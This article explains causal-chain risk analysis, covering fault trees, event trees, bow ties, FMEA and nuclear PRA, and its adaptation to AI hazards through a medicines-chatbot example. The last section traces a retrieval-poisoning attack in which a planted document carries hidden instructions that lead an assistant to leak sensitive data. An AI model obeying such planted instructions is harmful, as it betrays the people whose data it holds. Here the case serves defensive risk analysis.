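# Causal-chain risk analysis of AI hazards

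## Source, pathway and consequence as parts of a risk

Causal-chain risk analysis assesses a danger by splitting it into a source, a pathway and a consequence, then examining each part and the links between them. The alternative is a holistic rating, in which an assessor judges the whole risk at once, for instance as "high". Safety engineers and environmental regulators have used causal chains for decades. Since 2025, several research groups have adapted the method to general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many different uses, such as large language models. Few people have yet tested whether it improves assessments of AI risk, so much of the case for it rests on experience in other fields.

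Suppose a patient asks a medicines chatbot how much of a drug to take, and the chatbot gives a figure ten times too high. The patient believes it, does not check the leaflet in the packet, swallows the tablets and ends up in hospital. The source is the chatbot's tendency to state wrong doses. The pathway runs from the question, through the wrong answer and the patient's trust in it, to the swallowed tablets, and the consequence is the poisoning.

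A source is anything with the potential to cause harm. Here it is a defect, but it can also be a capability or a stored toxin. A pathway is the ordered set of events and conditions by which the source leads to a consequence. The consequence, or harm, is the damage at the end, which analysts state in units such as deaths or money where they can. A scenario is one specific chain from a named source to a named consequence, and the initiating event is the event that starts it, here the wrong answer to this patient. A barrier is a safeguard that can stop the scenario at a given step. The leaflet was a barrier, but it failed because the patient never read it. A pharmacist or a filter on the chatbot's output would also be a barrier. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.

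### Hazard, threat, risk source and risk

Most safety engineers say "hazard" where the definitions above have "source". The usage goes back to *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. That probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a "hazardous event" that can cause harm, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the chatbot, these would be how often patients ask it about doses, how often it answers wrongly, and how often somebody notices in time.

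A hazard is a thing or a property, and a risk is a judgement about what that thing is likely to do. Ordinary speech doesn't separate the two, and some languages have one word for both. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, warns that the French *risque* also means the potential source of harm.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, defines risk much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. A "risk source" is any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. The standard does not define "hazard" or "threat", but a companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, defines both. India has adopted that vocabulary word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). It defines a hazard as a source of potential harm, which can be a risk source. It defines a threat as a potential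 source of "danger, harm, or other undesirable outcome", and a note adds that loss is likely in such a situation and that the party facing it has relatively little control.

The choice of standard changes what an assessor looks for. Under ISO 31000, the chatbot company would list a lawsuit, a lost contract and perhaps an unexpectedly successful launch among its risks, because all of these affect its objectives. Under Guide 51, it would list the poisoning of a patient. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer Guide 51 for AI because ISO 31000 is mainly about risks to an organisation, while the risks of advanced AI fall on society as well as the developer. They also use "threat" more narrowly than the ISO vocabulary does. They describe threat modelling as usually involving a pathway that includes an adversary who intends to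 cause harm, such as a cyber criminal or a terrorist group. The chatbot's wrong dose is a hazard without a threat in this sense, but there would be a threat if somebody had tampered with the chatbot to make it poison people.

### The source-pathway-receptor test

Environmental regulators use the chain to test whether a risk exists. Under the British government's guidance on contaminated land, *LCRM* (2025), assessors look for a source (a contaminant in, on or under the land), a receptor (something the contaminant could harm, such as a person, a river or a crop) and a pathway by which the contaminant could reach the receptor. Together these form a "contaminant linkage". Without a linkage there is no risk, even where the contaminant is present. For example, solvent under an old factory is a source, and it becomes a risk to a household if it can seep through the ground into their drinking well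 or rise as vapour into their rooms.

Flood analysts apply the same test and add the consequence as a fourth term. *Language of Risk* (Samuels and Gouldby, 2009), a glossary for a large European research project on floods, gives heavy rain as the source, the houses on the flood plain as the receptor, and the routes the water takes, including flood defences, as the pathway. *Source-Pathway-Receptor framework* (Sayers, 2017) splits the probability of a flood at a given place into the probability of the storm (the source) and the probability that the water reaches that place (the pathway), which depends on how the channels and wetlands in between perform.

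Suppose the chatbot runs only on a test machine, where engineers type in questions and nobody takes any medicine based on the answers. The source is present but there is no receptor, so by this test there is no risk to patients. When the company releases the chatbot, the linkage appears, although the model has not changed. Similarly, *LCRM* warns that a new linkage can arise on land when a contaminant migrates or the use of the land changes, and that one contaminant may have links to several receptors at once.

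The test checks whether a source, pathway and consequence are all present, but it does not measure how large the resulting risk is. It can also miss a risk if the assessor overlooks one of these parts. On a plot of land, an assessor can dig, sample the groundwater and find out who lives next door. With an AI system that millions of people use for their own purposes, assessors often conclude that there is no pathway only because nobody has thought of one yet.

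### From hazard to harm in medical devices

Makers of medical devices use a more detailed chain from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for their industry. It runs from a hazard, through a sequence of events, to a hazardous situation and then to harm. The added link is the hazardous situation, a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. *ISO 14971 Basic Concepts*, a practitioner's guide, illustrates the chain with an air crash. In the sequence of events, a faulty sensor set off an automatic system that lowered the aircraft's nose, the pilots tried to raise it, and the system kept pushing it down. The hazardous situation was an aircraft that could not gain height after take-off, and the harm was a crash that killed everyone on board.

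Manufacturers often find it hard to tell a hazard from a hazardous situation. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, describes wrong information as a notorious case, because ISO 14971 includes it among its examples of hazards, yet a wrong figure on a screen cannot directly harm anyone. Likewise, the chatbot's wrong answer does nothing to the patient's liver until the patient acts on it. The hazard is therefore the incorrect dose information, and the sequence of events is that the patient reads it, trusts it and skips the leaflet. The hazardous situation is a patient who has just swallowed ten times the right dose. The harm is the injury that may follow, though some people survive an overdose unhurt.

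This break in the middle of the chain allows a simple calculation. Let P1 be the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 the probability that it leads to harm once it has arisen. Then

probability of harm = P1 × P2.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in a thousand uses of the chatbot ends with a patient taking a tenfold dose, and that one in ten of these overdoses causes an injury. The probability of injury is then 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per use, so a million uses would lead to about a hundred injured patients.

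P2 is a conditional probability, the chance of injury among people who have already taken the overdose. An analyst who used the chance of injury among all users instead would count the rarity of overdoses twice. P1 can be broken down further. One use in a thousand might mean that the chatbot gives a tenfold dose once in a hundred uses and that patients act on one such answer in ten. Separating P1 from P2 is also practical, because the company can estimate P1 from its logs and from trials with users, while toxicologists can estimate P2. Multiplying the two gives only the probability of harm. A statement of the risk must also include the severity of the harm, and an overdose that can cause both nausea and liver failure needs a separate P2 for each.

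### Risk as a set of scenarios

The chatbot can hurt people in more ways than one, and a single chain describes only one of them. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two American risk analysts, dealt with this in 1981 with a definition that most later work on quantified risk has built on. As Touzet and colleagues summarise it, risk is a triplet: a scenario that describes what can happen, the likelihood of that scenario, and its consequences. The whole risk of an activity is the set of all such triplets,

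R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequence. Part of the set for the chatbot, again with invented figures, might look like this:

| Scenario | Likelihood per use | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An adult takes ten times the right dose | 0.0001 | A stay in hospital |
| A parent gives an infant ten times the right dose | 0.000001 | A death |
| A patient takes a tenth of the right dose | 0.001 | An illness that lasts a week longer |

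Multiplying each likelihood by its consequence and adding up the results loses information that the set of triplets keeps. If a death counts as a hundred hospital stays, the first two rows have the same product, and the total does not show whether the chatbot injures many adults or kills a few infants. A regulator might well treat those two cases differently. Samuels and Gouldby make a related correction for floods. They explain that the familiar formula "probability × consequence" is a combination across all possible floods, and they prefer to write risk as a function of probability and consequence.

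In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts apply this definition by listing scenarios and giving each a likelihood and a consequence. To fill in the list, they can use fault trees, which trace failures back to their causes, and event trees, which trace them forward to their consequences. An obvious weakness is that the list omits scenarios nobody has thought of, which makes the total risk look lower than it is.

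### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study natural disasters usually divide risk differently, into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) argue for applying this division to AI. In their main example, a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, with its frequency and intensity. Exposure is the number of people, buildings and other assets the eruption would affect. Vulnerability is how badly it would harm them, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. As with contaminated land, there is no risk unless all three components are present.

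For the chatbot, the hazard would be its wrong answers, the exposure would be the number of patients who ask it about doses, and vulnerability would be high among people with weak kidneys or no pharmacist nearby. Unlike a causal chain, this division cannot show which event had to happen first or at what point a leaflet or a pharmacist might have stopped the overdose, because the three conditions hold at the same time.

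The division is better at showing what kinds of remedy exist. Zanotti and colleagues point out that governments removed a hazard when they banned asbestos, that closing a cracked bridge reduces exposure, and that antivirus software makes computer users less vulnerable. They also stress that a minor hazard can create a high risk when exposure is large enough. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of injury per use matters far more in an app that answers a hundred million questions a year than in a pilot study with fifty patients. An analyst who traces the chain of events for a single patient can easily overlook this effect of scale.

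The two approaches are compatible. Guide 51 includes exposure among the elements of probability. Samuels and Gouldby start from the source-pathway-receptor chain and express risk as a function of the probability of the hazard and the exposure, susceptibility and value of the receptors. They group susceptibility and value as vulnerability.

### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

AI developers mostly measure what their models can do by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and reporting the scores. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to estimate AI risk were largely limited to measurements of this kind, and they object that capabilities "are sources of risks, not risks themselves". A capability score is an input to a risk model. To estimate harm and its likelihood, the risk model must also include the rest of the chain, such as how attackers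 behave, which targets they choose and how the harm occurs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, likewise want risk models to go beyond isolated measures of capability and represent how harms arise once people and institutions use the system.

The chatbot's risk can vary by a factor of a hundred between settings while its test score stays the same. Suppose it scores 99 per cent on a test of drug doses, and every error is a tenfold overdose. If patients act on one wrong answer in ten, and one overdose in ten causes injury, the probability of injury is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per use, as before. A pharmacist who catches nine errors in ten would reduce it to 0.00001. If the chatbot is instead connected to an infusion pump that carries out every answer unchecked, the probability rises to 0.001.

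Risk can rise even as a model's score improves. If the company halves the error rate to 0.005, but patients come to trust the chatbot so much that they act on half of its wrong answers instead of a tenth, the probability of injury rises to 0.00025. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a better score indicates a larger source, as when a model does well on questions about making toxins. That score still doesn't measure the risk, because harm also requires someone to want the toxin, obtain the materials, make it work and release it.

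A very low score on a capability test can be enough to rule out a scenario, because the causal chain is broken if it depends on the model doing something it cannot do. This holds only if the test measures the right ability, and it may not. Touzet and colleagues note that performance on one benchmark probably reflects several capabilities at once.

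## How safety engineers trace a chain of events

Engineers build the scenarios for a probabilistic risk assessment with a few types of diagrams and tables, which differ in their starting point and the direction in which they follow the chain of events.

| Technique | Starting point | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | An unwanted event | Backward, to its causes | The combinations of failures that would produce the event, and its probability |
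| Event tree | An initiating event | Forward, to the possible outcomes | A list of accident sequences, each with a frequency |
| Bow tie | An event in the middle of the chain | Both ways | A picture of the causes, barriers and consequences |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A component or a step in a process | Forward, to the effects of its failure | A table of failures, often ranked by priority |

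### Fault trees

According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962 to analyse the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch control system. To draw one, an analyst needs to know how the system works and how often its parts fail. The analyst writes the unwanted event, known as the top event, at the top of the page and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause, until they reach failures simple enough to have a known probability.

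Symbols called gates join each event to the causes below it. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the event, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur.

In *Fault Tree Analysis*, Lunt draws a small tree for a fire protection system. The top event is that the system does not respond to a fire. This happens if the water does not flow or the detectors miss the fire, so these two causes join at an OR gate. The water does not flow if the pump fails to start or the nozzles are blocked, so this is also an OR gate. The detectors miss the fire only if the heat detector and the smoke detector both fail, so this is an AND gate.

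In an invented example, the pump fails in 0.01 of fires, the nozzles in 0.002, the heat detector in 0.05 and the smoke detector in 0.04. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent failures, so both detectors fail with probability 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. At an OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities, so the water fails to flow with probability 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012. The whole system fails if the water fails to flow or both detectors fail, which has probability 0.012 + 0.002 = 0.014.

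Adding the probabilities is an approximation, because it double-counts the cases where both causes occur. For two independent causes with probabilities p and q, the exact figure is p + q − pq. The difference hardly matters when both are small, as they usually are in engineering. But if each were 0.6, adding them would give an impossible 1.2, while the exact figure is 0.84.

The tree also gives a list of minimal cut sets, which *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* describes as the minimal combinations of component failures that cause the top event. The fire system has three: failure of the pump, failure of the nozzles, and failure of both detectors. Failure of the pump and the heat detector together would also disable the system, but that set is not minimal because the pump failure alone is enough. The list shows where the system is weakest, even before anyone has estimated a probability.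 Here the pump accounts for 0.01 of the total probability of 0.014, so a backup pump would help far more than a third detector. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to choose which scenarios to quantify first.

Trees for real systems are much larger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which assessed accident risks at American nuclear power plants, was the first large application of fault trees and event trees. In one of its simplified examples, the top event is the loss of electric power to a reactor's safety equipment. The equipment needs alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch the alternating current on, so losing either causes the top event. If each fails with probability 0.001, the top event has a probability of about 0.002. One level down, the alternating current fails only if the plant loses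 both the public grid and its own diesel generators.

The NRC team analyzed failures at the level of pumps and valves because these had failed often enough to provide useful statistics, while whole systems rarely had. The work was slow and depended heavily on the analyst's skill. Two analysts could draw trees for the same system that looked quite different but were both correct and gave the same probability.

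### Event trees

An event tree runs the other way, from an initiating event to everything that might follow. In an NRC example, a large pipe bursts in the circuit that cools the reactor. Four systems affect what happens next: electric power, emergency cooling of the core, the equipment that removes radioactive material from the air inside the building, and the containment building itself. The analyst puts them in the order they influence the accident and splits the tree at each one into an upper branch for success and a lower branch for failure.

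Four systems with two branches each give 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences. But none of the other three systems works without power, so the eight sequences that begin with a power failure reduce to one, leaving nine.

To calculate how often a sequence occurs, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch that follows. The analyst then adds the frequencies of all the sequences that lead to the same outcome, as NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains. The branch probabilities mostly come from fault trees. In the procedure that NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* sets out, each system named in the event tree has its own fault tree.

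The probability of each branch depends on what has already happened in that sequence. The emergency cooling, for instance, may be more likely to fail if the water sprays inside the containment building have failed. The two-way split is also a simplification, because equipment can partly work. In doubtful cases, the NRC team counted a partly working system as failed, and it treated the core as either fully melted or not melted at all. Both choices raise the estimated risk.

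An invented example with two barriers shows the arithmetic. A driver delivering solvent to a factory pumps too much into the storage tank 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An automatic valve should cut off the flow, but it fails with probability 0.01. If it fails, an alarm should alert a worker who stops the pump, and this fails with probability 0.05. If the two barriers fail independently, solvent spills

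0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 times a year,

or once in 20,000 years.

### Common-cause failure

That figure is too low if something can disable both barriers at once. Suppose that a tenth of the valve's failures are due to a stuck level gauge, and that the alarm relies on the same gauge. In those cases the alarm is certain to fail. In the other nine-tenths, it still fails one time in twenty. Once the valve has failed, the probability that the alarm fails too is therefore

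0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145,

and the frequency of a spill is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.145 = 0.000145 a year, or about once in 6,900 years. This is nearly three times the earlier figure.

| Outcome of an overfilled tank | Times a year, independent barriers | Times a year, shared gauge |
|---|---|---|
| The valve stops the flow | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| The valve fails and the alarm works | 0.00095 | 0.000855 |
| Both fail and solvent spills | 0.00005 | 0.000145 |

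This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several barriers. It is hard to spot by testing barriers one at a time. Across all overfilled tanks, the shared gauge raises the alarm's probability of failure only from 0.05 to about 0.051, because the valve rarely fails, but the added failures all occur when the valve has failed and the alarm is needed.

Common causes also change which improvements are worth making. If the barriers were independent, an alarm ten times as reliable would make spills ten times rarer. With the shared gauge, that alarm would only reduce the frequency from 0.000145 to about 0.000105 a year, and even a perfect alarm would leave it at 0.0001. Giving the alarm its own gauge would bring the frequency back to 0.00005. A third barrier would achieve little if it also depended on the shared gauge.

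Components can also fail together without sharing parts. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. Fires, floods and manufacturing defects can have the same effect. Bartel also shows that an estimate can be badly wrong if it doesn't allow for such causes. In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident. The contractor put it between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower end, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The commission attributed the large error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

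The NRC team therefore looked for common causes when it drew the trees, when it put numbers on them, and in a final review of the most important sequences. Where the failure of one system would disable another, the team used a single, larger probability instead of multiplying two small ones. It checked whether an operator might repeat a mistake and whether technicians would service several components together. It also calculated the most that an undiscovered common cause could add to the risk, and re-examined the equipment if that amount was large.

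When engineers can't name the shared cause, they often use the beta-factor model, in which they attribute a fixed fraction of a component's failures, β, to unnamed common causes. The tenth in the solvent example plays a similar role. If β is a guess, much of the final figure is also a guess, because common causes can easily contribute more than all the independent failures together. In the solvent example, the stuck gauge alone accounts for 0.0001 of the 0.000145 spills a year.

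### Bow ties

A bow tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree around one central event, with causes fanning out to the left and consequences to the right. Touzet and colleagues distinguish preventive barriers on the left, which stop the central event from happening, from mitigative barriers on the right, which limit the damage if it does.

For the medicines chatbot, the central event could be a patient swallowing ten times the right dose. The possible causes would go on the left, such as a wrong answer from the chatbot or a correct answer that the patient misreads. The preventive barriers would include a filter on the chatbot's output, the leaflet and the pharmacist. Nausea, liver failure and death would go on the right, with barriers such as a call to a poison centre and hospital treatment. The left side determines P1, the probability of the hazardous situation, and the right side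 determines P2, the probability that it leads to harm.

Engineers can use the diagram to find gaps. A company might find five barriers on the left of its bow tie and none on the right, so it has planned to prevent overdoses but not to deal with one. The same can happen with AI risks where most of the effort goes into prevention. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow tie whose central event is people losing control of a powerful AI agent. They put limits on computing power and tests for abnormal behaviour on the left, and an internationally coordinated shutdown on the right.

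A bow tie diagram can also make a system look safer than it is. Many people who draw one leave out the gates and the probabilities, so five barriers in a row look like five independent layers of protection even if they all rely on the same gauge or the same overworked pharmacist.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing a system's components or a process's steps, then records how each could fail (the failure mode), why, what the effects would be and how to prevent or limit them. One line for the solvent tank might read: the level gauge sticks at a low reading because of dirt on the float; the valve stays open and the alarm stays silent; the tank overflows. By working forward from the gauge, the analyst finds the common cause that the first calculation missed.

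Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits systems with many parts, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine the final accident in advance. But analysts normally consider one failure at a time, so they can overlook accidents that need two unrelated failures. A fault tree is better at finding these. NASA engineers relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986, according to the agency's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

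An FMEA can produce hundreds of lines, so engineers need a way to rank them. An extended version, FMECA, adds an analysis of criticality, which is usually a function of a failure's severity and probability. A popular shortcut is the risk priority number. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and engineers look first at the failures with the highest numbers.

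The numbers here mean something different from those in the similar calculation for the solvent tank. If a valve fails in 0.01 of cases and an alarm fails in 0.05 of those, multiplying the two gives the fraction of cases in which both fail. But a score of 8 for occurrence means only that a failure is more frequent than one with a score of 4, not that it happens twice as often. On many scales, each extra point stands for a much larger jump than that.

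The risk priority number can rank two failures in the wrong order if each extra point on its three scales means ten times the damage, ten times the frequency, or ten times the chance that nobody notices in time.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Actual risk, relative to the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge sticks at a low reading | 8 | 2 | 5 | 80 | 10 |
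| The valve drips after closing | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 1 |

The dripping valve gets the higher priority, although the stuck gauge is ten times as risky. The gauge is three points worse on severity, one point worse on detection, and three points better on occurrence, so it is one point, or a factor of ten, worse overall. Scores on such a scale are logarithms of the underlying quantities, so the analyst should add them instead of multiplying them. The totals are then 15 for the gauge and 14 for the valve, which correctly ranks the gauge first.

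Real scales are rarely this regular, so adding the scores does not always fix the problem. Very different failures can also have the same product. A failure that kills people but is rare and easy to detect (10 × 2 × 2) gets the same 40 as a nuisance that is more frequent and harder to detect (2 × 4 × 5). Because the product has no units, nobody can use a risk priority number to work out how many accidents to expect each year. It can be a convenient way to sort a long list, but a team that treats it as a measure of risk is likely to spend money on the wrong faults.

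### From the reactor core to the public

A nuclear PRA covers the chain from a fault in the plant to injuries in the surrounding towns. Engineers divide the analysis into three levels, and each level supplies the starting conditions for the next, as the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* explains.

In Level 1, analysts use event trees and fault trees to estimate how often accidents damage the reactor core. They calculate this core damage frequency by adding the frequencies of all the sequences that end in damage. Many of these sequences involve a loss of cooling, because the radioactive material in the fuel continues to give off heat after the reactor shuts down.

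Level 2 starts from a damaged core and follows the accident through the containment building. Analysts ask, for example, whether tubes in the steam generator burst and whether the remains of the core are in a form that can still be cooled. The result is the frequency of each type of release and its "source term", which includes how much radioactive material escapes, when, and with how much energy.

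Level 3 starts from the release and estimates the effects on people, land and property. These depend on the wind and rain, where people live and how quickly they leave. Only this last level estimates the risk to the public.

In an invented example, accidents damage the core 0.00001 times a year, one in ten of them breaches the containment, and the wind blows towards a nearby town one time in five. The town is then in the path of a release 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0000002 times a year, or twice in ten million years. Estimating how many residents would fall ill also requires calculating the doses they receive. The uncertainty usually grows along the chain. The NRC describes it as relatively small for Level 1, where engineers understand the reactor's protective systems well, and largest for Level 3, where results depend on highly variable factors such as the wind.

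The NRC study of 1975 already followed this whole chain. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the project, which began in 1972 and took about 70 person-years of work. His team chose one plant of each of the two main American reactor types. They used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths and fault trees to find the probabilities of the system failures along them. They then grouped the accidents by the radioactive release they would cause.

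For the last stage, the team used hourly weather records from six typical sites and census data on the people living around the reactors. It also modelled the evacuation of people living downwind within about 25 miles. It calculated the health effects of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population, and obtained the probability of each by multiplying

P(release) × P(weather) × P(population).

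This multiplication is valid only if the three are independent. The team considered the objection that a violent storm might itself cause an accident, but judged this highly unlikely and argued that such a storm would also reduce the harm by scattering the radioactive material quickly. That reasoning is more open to challenge than the multiplication, and a PRA contains many judgements of this kind. The study was controversial from the start for its estimates, and reviewers later concluded that the team had understated the uncertainty in them. Even so, the study's method became the model for later nuclear PRAs.

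### What the techniques assume

All of these techniques require analysts to name in advance the ways a system can fail. General Electric, which ran plutonium-producing reactors for the US government, could not meet this requirement in an early attempt. In 1953, Bartel recounts, the company's statistics director at the reactor site proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each and combining them. Eight months later, the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff found it hard to imagine all the paths to failure, and the statisticians and engineers did not understand each other's work.

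Fault trees and event trees made the search more systematic but not complete. The NRC team acknowledged that it could not prove it had included every important sequence, although it thought a serious omission unlikely. It also left deliberate human acts out of its estimates. Saboteurs are hard to fit into a fault tree because they can choose which components to attack and may disable two barriers together. The frequency of accidental failures is therefore a poor guide to what they will do.

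Jackson and colleagues argue that classical probabilistic risk assessment is a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation, because it requires engineers to specify failures in advance. A pump can fail in only a few ways, most of which engineers have already seen. A language model's failures are harder to list because it answers questions on any subject, can give a wrong answer that looks right, and reaches its answers by a process that nobody can fully inspect. Harm can also occur when every part works as designed, so some engineers prefer system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

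Analysts must also decide where the system ends. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) use a telephone as an example in *Fault Tree Handbook*. If the bell is too quiet to hear from another room, the analyst can study only the telephone itself. If there is static on the line, the boundary must extend much further, perhaps to the local network. The analyst must also limit the level of detail, so that the study does not cover every screw. The handbook recommends stopping at components for which failure data can be obtained when the goal is to calculate probabilities.

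A change in the system can make the analysis obsolete. Vesely and colleagues point out that an aircraft that has lost one of its four engines is effectively a new system, with different landing characteristics, and that an altered design needs a new analysis. By the same reasoning, the medicines chatbot needs a new analysis each time its developer retrains it. The system's boundary is also hard to draw, because the chain that leads to an overdose includes the patient, the leaflet and the pharmacist, and the developer controls none of them.

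Finally, the analyst needs usable data on how often things fail. By 1975, American commercial reactors had operated for a total of a few hundred reactor-years, too few for reliable statistics on most components. So the NRC team used failure rates from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants, where similar pumps and valves work in similar conditions. It raised the rates for components that might have to operate in radiation or hot steam during an accident.

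Even so, most of the failure rates had uncertainty ranges spanning a factor of 10 or 100, and a few spanned a factor of 1,000. To carry this uncertainty through to the result, the team ran Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. This gives a range for the final probability instead of a single figure. The method does not correct input ranges that are wrong or account for failures missing from the tree.

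## Tracing AI hazards from system properties to harms

Nobody can list a language model's failures in advance the way engineers can list a pump's. Most researchers who adapt causal chains to AI therefore start with the system's properties, such as what it can do and what it is connected to, and ask what harm each could lead to.

The most detailed scheme of this kind is PRA for AI, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, an American non-profit. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes it. Assessors use a spreadsheet, still an early test version, that prompts them to think of scenarios and rate the likelihood and severity of each. The designers chose to cover many risks roughly instead of a few precisely, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

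### Four categories and five levels

The framework sorts aspects, the properties of an AI system and its surroundings, into four categories. A risk can start in any of three categories and ends in the fourth.

| Category | Place in the chain | What it covers | Example for a medicines chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Source | What the system can do | Answering patients in many languages |
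| Domain knowledge | Source | What it knows about high-risk fields | Drug doses |
| Affordances | Source | What it can reach, who can use it, and at what speed and scale | Access to a pharmacy's ordering system |
| Impact domains | Endpoint | The people, institutions or ecosystems that suffer the harm | The patient's body |

Affordances fit awkwardly among the sources because an assessor of contaminated land would call them pathways. For example, access to a medication ordering system harms nobody by itself, but it can let a wrong dose reach a patient.

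The framework has five nested levels: categories, groups, aspects, clusters of related hazards, and individual hazards. For example, the capabilities category contains a group called agency, which contains the aspect "autonomous data management", the ability to take in and organise data without supervision. One hazard under that aspect is that an attacker inserts a false document into the data.

The top three levels are fixed, and PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* lists all four categories, ten groups and 61 aspects in them. The two lower levels contain only examples, and assessors add their own from databases of past incidents or catalogues in other fields. Wisakanto and colleagues demonstrate this with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of computer attack techniques. They use its entry on phishing, or tricking people with fake messages, to identify a new AI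 hazard, in which an AI system tailors the messages to each victim.

The categories overlap on purpose, so that a hazard missed under one heading may be found under another. The overlap also makes hazards harder to count, because the same one may appear under several headings.

### Looking for hazards one property at a time

Assessors use bottleneck analysis to find hazards. They take one aspect of the system, imagine it at the highest plausible level for that system, hold everything else fixed and ask what new harm becomes possible. Suppose the chatbot's medical knowledge stays the same, but it can now send prescriptions straight to a pharmacy. A wrong dose could then reach patients who never asked about doses, so the pharmacy connection deserves close attention.

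The assessor can also apply the same method in reverse, starting with an impact domain, such as how a society forms its shared beliefs, and asking how the system at its most capable could exploit a weakness there.

Tables with nine levels per aspect help assessors judge how far a property could go. For the richness of a system's world model, level 1 means no meaningful ability, level 3 means the system can predict the direct results of its own outputs, and level 6 means it can predict what other intelligent agents will do. The upper levels are much less useful. Level 8, for example, extends the model to "alternate planes of existence", which nobody could test.

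Like failure mode and effects analysis, bottleneck analysis can miss harms that need two changes together, so the framework includes an optional second round in which assessors look at pairs. A team could get through the 45 pairs that ten groups give, but the 61 aspects give 1,830 pairs and 35,990 sets of three. Some important scenarios need three. For example, Wisakanto and colleagues describe a system with strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged network access, which could plan attacks that would be impossible with only two of these. For such cases, they recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead of going through every combination.

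### Harm from competence and from incompetence

Assessors also ask whether a harm would come from the system doing something well or doing it badly. A medical chatbot that gets a dose wrong by a factor of ten poses an incompetence-based hazard, while one so persuasive that it talks patients into buying drugs they don't need poses a competence-based hazard.

The distinction matters because ordinary tests mostly detect incompetence. An accuracy test would catch the wrong dose, but the persuasive chatbot might pass every test its developer wrote. Competence and incompetence can also combine. A system that plans well but does not understand the side effects of its plans can carry out a dangerous plan effectively.

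To prompt assessors, the framework gives examples of both competence and incompetence at each level of severity. In a mild example of competence, a system's reasoning leads to the discovery of a new scam that someone uses a few times to steal about $20 million. In a much more severe example of incompetence, a system in a high-risk field overlooks key considerations and causes losses equivalent to $500 billion.

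Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause larger harms than incompetence. This prediction is plausible for systems much more capable than people, but it depends on how much responsibility people give to systems that are not competent enough. Their own table of examples includes a global catastrophe that begins with bad advice on geopolitical strategy.

### From a planted document to a data leak

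Once assessors find a hazard, they trace the pathway from it to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues split each pathway into six elements and illustrate them with an attack on an AI assistant that looks up documents before it answers.

| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its store of knowledge |
| Hazard next to the source | An attacker can submit a document that contains false data or hidden instructions |
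| Intermediate step | The assistant processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation operator | During a routine query, the assistant retrieves the document and follows the instructions |
| Hazard next to the endpoint | It forwards sensitive data to somebody who should not have it |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security, where the harm is a breach of confidentiality |

Assessors can trace the pathway in either direction. They can work forward, as in an event tree, starting with the assistant's ability to take in documents and asking what could follow. This might also lead them to other harms, such as the assistant giving employees false figures. They can also work backward, as in a fault tree, starting with the leaked data and asking what could have caused it. They would probably notice that every route depends on the assistant's ability to send data outside the company.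 Removing that ability would block them all, including attacks nobody had thought of.

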